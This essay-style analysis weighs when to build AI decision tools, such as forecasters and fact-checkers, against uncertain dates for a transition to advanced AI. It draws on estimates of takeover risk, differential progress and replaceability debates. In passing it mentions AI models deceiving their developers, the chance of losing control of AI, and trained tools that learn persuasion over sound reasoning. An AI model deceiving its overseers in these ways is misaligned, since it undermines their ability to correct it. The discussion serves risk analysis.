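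Preventing AI systems from seizing control is worth more if the future that follows would be good. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good that future would be, given risks such as a coup or a major war. Both rated the future after a 2035 transition higher than the future after a 2027 one, by 29% in Taylor's estimate and 54% in MacAskill's. If the two dates are equally likely, work on the 2027 case therefore has to reduce the risk of a takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to be as valuable as work that reduces it by 1 point in the 2035 case.

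The exact figures deserve little trust. For 2027, Taylor gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would end up with power, and MacAskill gave 16%, both assuming that other disasters had not happened. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed their ranking of 2027 and 2035. The reasoning that leads to different advice for different people is more useful than the figures.

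They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do the most good by preparing for an early critical period, since skilled people will be scarcer than money. They think funders should lean towards dates around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. For work that aims to make the future better in other ways, such as improving how society forms its beliefs, they tentatively favour even later dates.

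A decision tool can belong to either kind of work. A system that helps AI company staff notice when a model is deceiving them is meant to prevent a takeover, so an early date suits it. A fact-checker for the general public mostly improves how society forms its beliefs, so on this reasoning its builders should give more weight to 2035 or 2045. A team with a single forecast might therefore choose different dates for different tools.

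A team that prepares for 2027 can start again with what it has learned if nothing happens, but a team that prepares for 2035 has no second chance if the danger comes in 2027. This is also a reason to favour early dates, but only to a point. The first team will have spent its money, officials who agreed to a tool because of an expected crisis may be less willing next time, and MacAskill and Taylor note that some work for later dates can't wait.

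Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Meeting both conditions is hard. Tool builders can more easily neglect the fallback, because a team working to a deadline has reason to put off thinking about what happens if the deadline passes.

### Hedging against a wrong date

Good data and evaluations are the most obvious hedge. A collection of government decisions that records what officials knew at the time and what happened afterwards could help train a forecaster in 2028 and a much better one in 2033. Ord's point that general resources can go to whatever turns out to matter applies here. But data and evaluations help only if the critical period comes later than expected, since developers are slow to change what they build in response to a new test. Later AI systems may also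 produce some of the same data easily, in which case the value would lie mainly in records that only people could have collected at the time.

A funder can also support tools due at different dates. Suppose there is an even chance that the event falls between months 12 and 36 and an even chance that it falls between months 30 and 60, as in the last row of the table. One proposal speeds up a tool due in month 24, and another speeds up its successor, due in month 45. Each proposal would gain three months with the full budget and would cut the chance of an error by the same amount.

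If the funder spends everything on the first tool, the chance of making a difference is 6.25%. Spending everything on the second gives half of 3/30, or 5%. If half the budget gains half the time for each tool, splitting gives about 5.6%. Splitting makes it less likely that a wrong date ruins the whole plan, but it doesn't raise the expected gain above that of funding only the first tool.

Splitting the budget works better when the first part of the money achieves the most. If half the budget gains two months for each tool instead of one and a half, the chance rises to 7.5%, which is higher than if the whole budget went to either tool. Early money may often achieve more, since the first few people on a project usually do the most urgent work. Splitting will be harder for a small team than for a funder, because two half-finished tools may gain no time at all.

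A team can prepare to build quickly when the danger becomes clearer, instead of guessing the date. It can keep its data in order, stay in touch with the officials who would use the tool, and agree with them in advance on how they would approve it. When a new model or threat appears, the team can then adapt an existing tool in weeks. This approach depends more on how soon the tool follows the danger than on the date, so it works whether the danger comes in 2027 or 2035.

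The team will be ready only if the warning it gets is longer than the time it still needs. A team that needs three months succeeds with four months' warning but fails with two. The COVID-19 challenge trials showed how much of that time preparation can take when nobody has done it beforehand. It therefore makes sense to complete the steps that take a fixed time, such as security approval, first, even if the team leaves most of the programming until later.

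Warnings may reach outsiders late. METR's measurements show faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, but METR published them in November 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a faster pace. If he is right, most people had the warning but waited for an independent group to confirm it. A team could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance which events would make it act, such as a certain result on a public test, instead of debating each new piece of evidence.

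Keeping engineers ready for an emergency is also expensive, and good ones tend to leave. A team can keep them busy by running a modest tool for real users, which shows whether the data and the approval process still work. But serving those users may distract the team from the danger it is preparing for, and an approval can lose its value when the officials who arranged it move to other jobs. The longer the critical period takes to arrive, the more often the team will have to persuade new officials.

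## When does bringing a tool forward do harm?

Bringing a tool forward does harm when the same work also brings the danger forward, or when the tool misleads the people who rely on it. A team that misjudges the critical period may waste its money, but it usually leaves the world no worse off.

### When the danger comes forward as well

Ord sets out the general problem in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he imagines a burst of faster progress that puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year of human life is worth 100 units, that each year is worth one unit more than the last, and that humanity ends after 100 years. The final year is then worth 199 units.

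Whether the burst does good depends on what sets the end date. An asteroid would strike on the same day whatever people had invented, so they would skip a year worth 100 units and gain one worth 200, leaving them 100 units ahead. If the end comes because people discover a cheap weapon that soon destroys them, the burst brings both the discovery and the end a year earlier. Nothing replaces the year they skipped, so they lose 100 units. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

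In the symbols used earlier, with vₑ now the value of a year at the end, the advance is worth (vₑ − v₀) × δt if the end date is fixed and −v₀ × δt if the end moves with progress. Ord doesn't try to settle which case is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He thinks economists have missed the question because they usually model progress as continuing forever.

For someone unsure whether the end would move, the expected value with the numbers above is positive if the chance that it moves is below 50%. If the final year were ten times as good as the present one, that threshold would rise to 90%. A person could therefore believe that humanity will probably cause its own end and still favour advancing everything, as long as they expected the future to be much better than the present.

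Advancing everything by the same amount leaves the gaps between developments unchanged. If people by default learn to make a deadly virus two years before they learn to stop it, they still face two unprotected years after the advance. Bringing only the defence forward shortens that gap and may prevent humanity's end. Ord regards this as a different kind of intervention, which he calls differential progress, another name for Bostrom's principle.

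He argues that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse still. He warns that this may have an uncomfortable consequence, which is that people might need to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delay technological, economic and scientific progress. A forecasting tool for ministers involves both kinds of progress, since it is meant to improve institutions but depends on AI.

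Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a reason to favour bringing all technology forward. In their basic model, each year spent at a given level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers total risk, unless the danger never dies away, in which case a catastrophe is certain at any speed. They add that richer societies will give up more for safety, so faster growth also makes them safer sooner. In a version from December 2025, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

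Their basic result depends on the danger building up over time. They acknowledge that if the danger instead comes from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of machine, hurrying may not change the chance of disaster. A disaster would then happen a year sooner, which is the lost year Ord describes.

The result also requires a perfectly balanced advance. In one of their examples, the risk per year is the riskiness of technology, which grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule as 1/(1 + t)². If k is one half, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology alone speeds up so that k is above one, the chance is zero. Their model and Ord's can give different results for advancing everything, but in both of them it matters a lot which technologies advance ahead of others.

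### When work on the tool hastens AI in general

In the worked example, the team's effort did not change when the danger arrived. Appendix 1 of Forethought's case for AI tools considers what happens when such effort does change the date. Some tools, such as automated negotiators, are peripheral to AI progress. They could hasten it only by adding to general excitement and investment, and they also slow it a little by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. A system that automates research in one field is more worrying, because the same methods may help people automate research in other fields, including AI.

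For such a tool, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AI as a whole came later. Hastening AI counts against a project but doesn't rule it out. Forethought thinks some tools will still be worth building, however bad someone considers faster AI. It also expects going without them to become more harmful as AI applications do more of the world's important work.

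In the worked example, the forecaster's ordering value was 0.10 percentage points, after allowing for the 60% chance that the effort gains no time. Suppose the effort also brings the danger forward by d months, whether or not it succeeds. The tool then loses d months of its head start, each worth 2/24, or about 0.083, percentage points. All other preparation loses d months as well. If a month of that preparation would cut the chance of a grave error by v percentage points, the effort does net harm when d × (0.083 + v) exceeds 0.10.

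| Value of one month's general delay (v) | The effort does net harm if it hastens the danger by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 23 days |
| 0.5 points | 5 days |
| 5 points | 14 hours |

These values of v are invented, and the range is wide because nobody knows what a month of delay would achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) explores this uncertainty with a model of AI companies. The model separates the danger of having a powerful system in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step however slowly people take it. Delay therefore adds to the first danger and does not reduce the second, unless people use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, the company has to make its final system about 57 times less dangerous to meet a cap on monthly risk. That takes at least 17.2 months with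 all its computing power on safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, more than the 30 the scenario allows.

Delay could also greatly reduce the risk in this scenario. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. It falls to 8% if the company can delay by up to a year and does safety research before developing stronger models, provided that the research is productive enough. That is a drop of more than five percentage points for each month of delay, but most of it comes from how much computing power goes to safety. A month in which companies carried on as usual would be worth much less, and might even do harm if they had already deployed a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project based these figures on judgement, not measurement.

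Funders of tools that might spill over should therefore estimate the spillover first. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), similarly concludes that regulators lose little by fixing the share of computing power for safety before they know how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable. In that case, the spillover affects which plans are feasible.

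Tools that help AI companies' own staff have the largest spillovers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers an extreme case. If AI help were as useful to Anthropic's technical staff as working four times as many hours, the writer's median estimate for when an automated coder arrives would move from four years away to about 1.3. The writer thinks such a large effect is very unlikely. Part of the change would come from learning that AI was more capable than expected, rather than from the help itself.

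This creates a problem for builders, because Finnveden counts AI company staff among the most important users of decision tools. A tool that helps them notice when a model is deceiving them adds little to AI capability, but one that predicts which experiments will work could speed up everything the company does. Builders face the same problem when they choose work that will outlast the next model. A large collection of well-reasoned decisions stays useful partly because anyone can train a general model on it, whereas a ministry's approval process adds almost nothing to general AI capability.

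### When the tool itself does the damage

A decision tool can also do harm without affecting AI in general. In its article on automated research, Forethought worries most about tools misleading people without anyone noticing, and about trust in a bad tool becoming hard to undo. It argues that both could happen but reports no cases of either.

Tools are most likely to mislead people unnoticed where nobody can check the answers. Developers improve a tool by some measure of quality, and if that measure is slightly wrong, improving the tool makes it better at the wrong thing. A philosophy assistant trained on what its users find helpful might learn to produce persuasive arguments rather than sound ones. In Forethought's most extreme example, people who get bad advice about whether AI systems are conscious might hand the future over to systems that feel nothing, or mistreat systems that do feel.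 Developers could have AI judges check the answers, but small errors in the judges might grow as each system trains the next.

Forecasters are safer in this respect, but their predictions may eventually become self-fulfilling. If enough people trust a forecaster, its prediction of a bank run could start one. Forethought thinks forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became serious, which leaves time to work out a response.

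Because trust and adoption reinforce each other, an early lead can also entrench a bad tool. Someone with a political agenda might build a fact-checker that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks a more likely case is a mediocre tool that arrives early, gains users and recommends itself over better rivals because its owner profits from doing so.

Bringing a good tool forward may also do harm if the wrong people get it first. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's forum post about the order of AI's effects worried that a government with authoritarian leanings could get powerful strategic advice before anyone else and use it to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public ever learning that the tool existed. Vaintrob agreed that who gets access matters. Another participant suggested that spreading access would help if people can also use the tool to counter its misuse. For example, it may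 be easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to write one that does so secretly. That works only if the proposal is visible and people know what to look for. If one user gets this kind of tool three months before its rivals, nobody can check that user during those months.

People who rely on AI may also lose the ability to reason without it. This decline would have happened anyway, and bringing the tool forward by three months only makes it start three months sooner. The earlier start matters mostly if a crisis comes while the tool is unavailable or wrong, because staff will then be somewhat more out of practice.

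Forethought responds to the worry about misplaced trust by arguing that some tool will win early trust in any case. It doubts that bad tools are more likely to win if tools arrive sooner, and adds in a footnote that people who worry about this might do harm by leaving the field to others. Automation strengthens the point because building a good fact-checker today takes editorial judgement, which responsible groups tend to have. Once AI does the building, less responsible groups can make one too, if they can pay for the computing power.

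The strength of the reply depends on how much better the team's tool is than the likely winner. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tool people would otherwise settle on is seriously misleading. A careful team, whose own tool has a 10% chance of being misleading, has an even chance of winning their trust instead. The overall risk then falls to 20%. The team's entry might make its rivals hurry and skip tests, but their risk would have to rise from 30% to 50% to cancel the gain. If the team's tool is no better than the others, though, entering doesn't reduce the risk, and most teams believe that their own tool is better. Outsiders can test that belief for a forecaster by scoring its predictions, but they can't do the same for an assistant that does philosophy.

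Bringing a misleading tool forward can do harm if people would otherwise have trusted no tool during the critical period. A ministry that would have relied on its own staff until 2030 might start relying on a misleading adviser in 2028 because a team built it early. Forethought worries that people may adopt philosophical assistants before anyone can tell whether they help. Small organisations might do better to test other people's tools in public, which Forethought considers cheaper than building rival ones. Public testing also gives larger builders a reason to be honest and leaves nobody dependent on a small team's product.

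### Counting months on both sides

Forethought points out that some tool would have won early trust anyway. People use the same argument to dismiss small AI projects and to excuse harmful work, as when they say that a job in a harmful industry does no harm because someone else would have taken it. Kuhn replies in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than filling a fixed number of places, so one more employee means more work done. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours had made replaceability one of their key ideas, but they explain in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that they came to think people misuse it when they ignore direct harm.

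The excuse that someone else would have built it anyway may appeal to people because it matches how they assign blame. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg propose that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, and they test this in experiments. If they are right, people would give an AI developer with many rivals little blame for a dangerous system, even if the developer brought it forward by months.

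Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Dafoe guesses came about two years early, shows how timing affects both sides of the argument. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, defended the work in a forum post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), arguing in part that other people had more and more reason to develop the method anyway. A critic replied that if others would have developed it anyway, his work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by making AI more capable. Someone, apparently Christiano himself, answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering, and that the harm from faster AI had to be weighed against the benefits.

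If the method came two years early, people had two extra years of the safety research it made possible, but also two extra years of more useful and profitable AI. The speed-up could differ between the two. Companies wanted well-behaved chatbots, so the commercial use might have come soon without Christiano, while the safety research might have come later. But anyone who claims a long speed-up for the benefit and a short one for the harm needs a separate reason for each.

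The same discussion produced guesses about how far ChatGPT's release in 2022 had brought advanced AI forward. Another commenter thought the release had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of $200–500 billion in 2023. The reply was that an extra 2–5% would hasten advanced AI by one or two weeks, and that the whole effect of the release was probably one to four weeks. The commenter who had suggested the $10 billion guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly into building more general AI and Google and Microsoft were now racing. The person who replied also thought it would be better to ask how much investment the release had moved forward, and by how long.

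In another forum discussion in 2023, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The writer whose plan was under discussion replied that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months, because research would have continued in the meantime. The commenter thought the true effect might be even larger, since each advance attracts more money and people. A later forum comment, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, says the company is currently shortening timelines "at least a little" and describes its founding as more significant. None of these commenters could test their guesses.

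If a month of delay is worth 0.5 points, as in the middle row of the table, the guesses for ChatGPT imply a loss of between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Even the lowest figure is about as large as the forecaster's whole expected gain of 0.10 points. But a forecaster for one ministry would attract a tiny fraction of the attention that ChatGPT did. If it had a thousandth of ChatGPT's effect, it would hasten AI by between ten minutes and three hours, well within even the strictest limit in the table. Forethought's distinction between peripheral tools and those that spill over therefore holds even if the guesses are far off, unless a month of delay is worth far more than five points.

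Holden Karnofsky uses a similar comparison to defend Anthropic. He works there and has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, who co-founded it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, the result would be only "a slight slowing down". He accepts that slower would be better, other things being equal, but he thinks the safety work that only a leading company can do is worth more. His position is consistent, but it needs an estimate of how long the slowdown would be, because anyone who values getting a good forecaster a few months earlier should also value delaying dangerous AI by a few months.

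In the ordering formula, delaying the danger by a month is worth as much as having the tool a month sooner. Forethought still prefers speeding up good tools to slowing down risky ones, because nearly everyone welcomes a good tool, whereas slowing others down creates opponents and may delay things people value. It also argues that if one developer stops, others may step in. But if they take two months, the danger comes two months later, and by Forethought's own reasoning about tools, that delay could matter.

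When builders estimate a tool's benefits, they have a motive to assume that rivals would have built it much later, and when they estimate its harms, that rivals would have built it soon anyway. A funder could reduce this bias by asking someone outside the project how long rivals would need to do the same work, without saying whether a longer estimate would count for or against the project.
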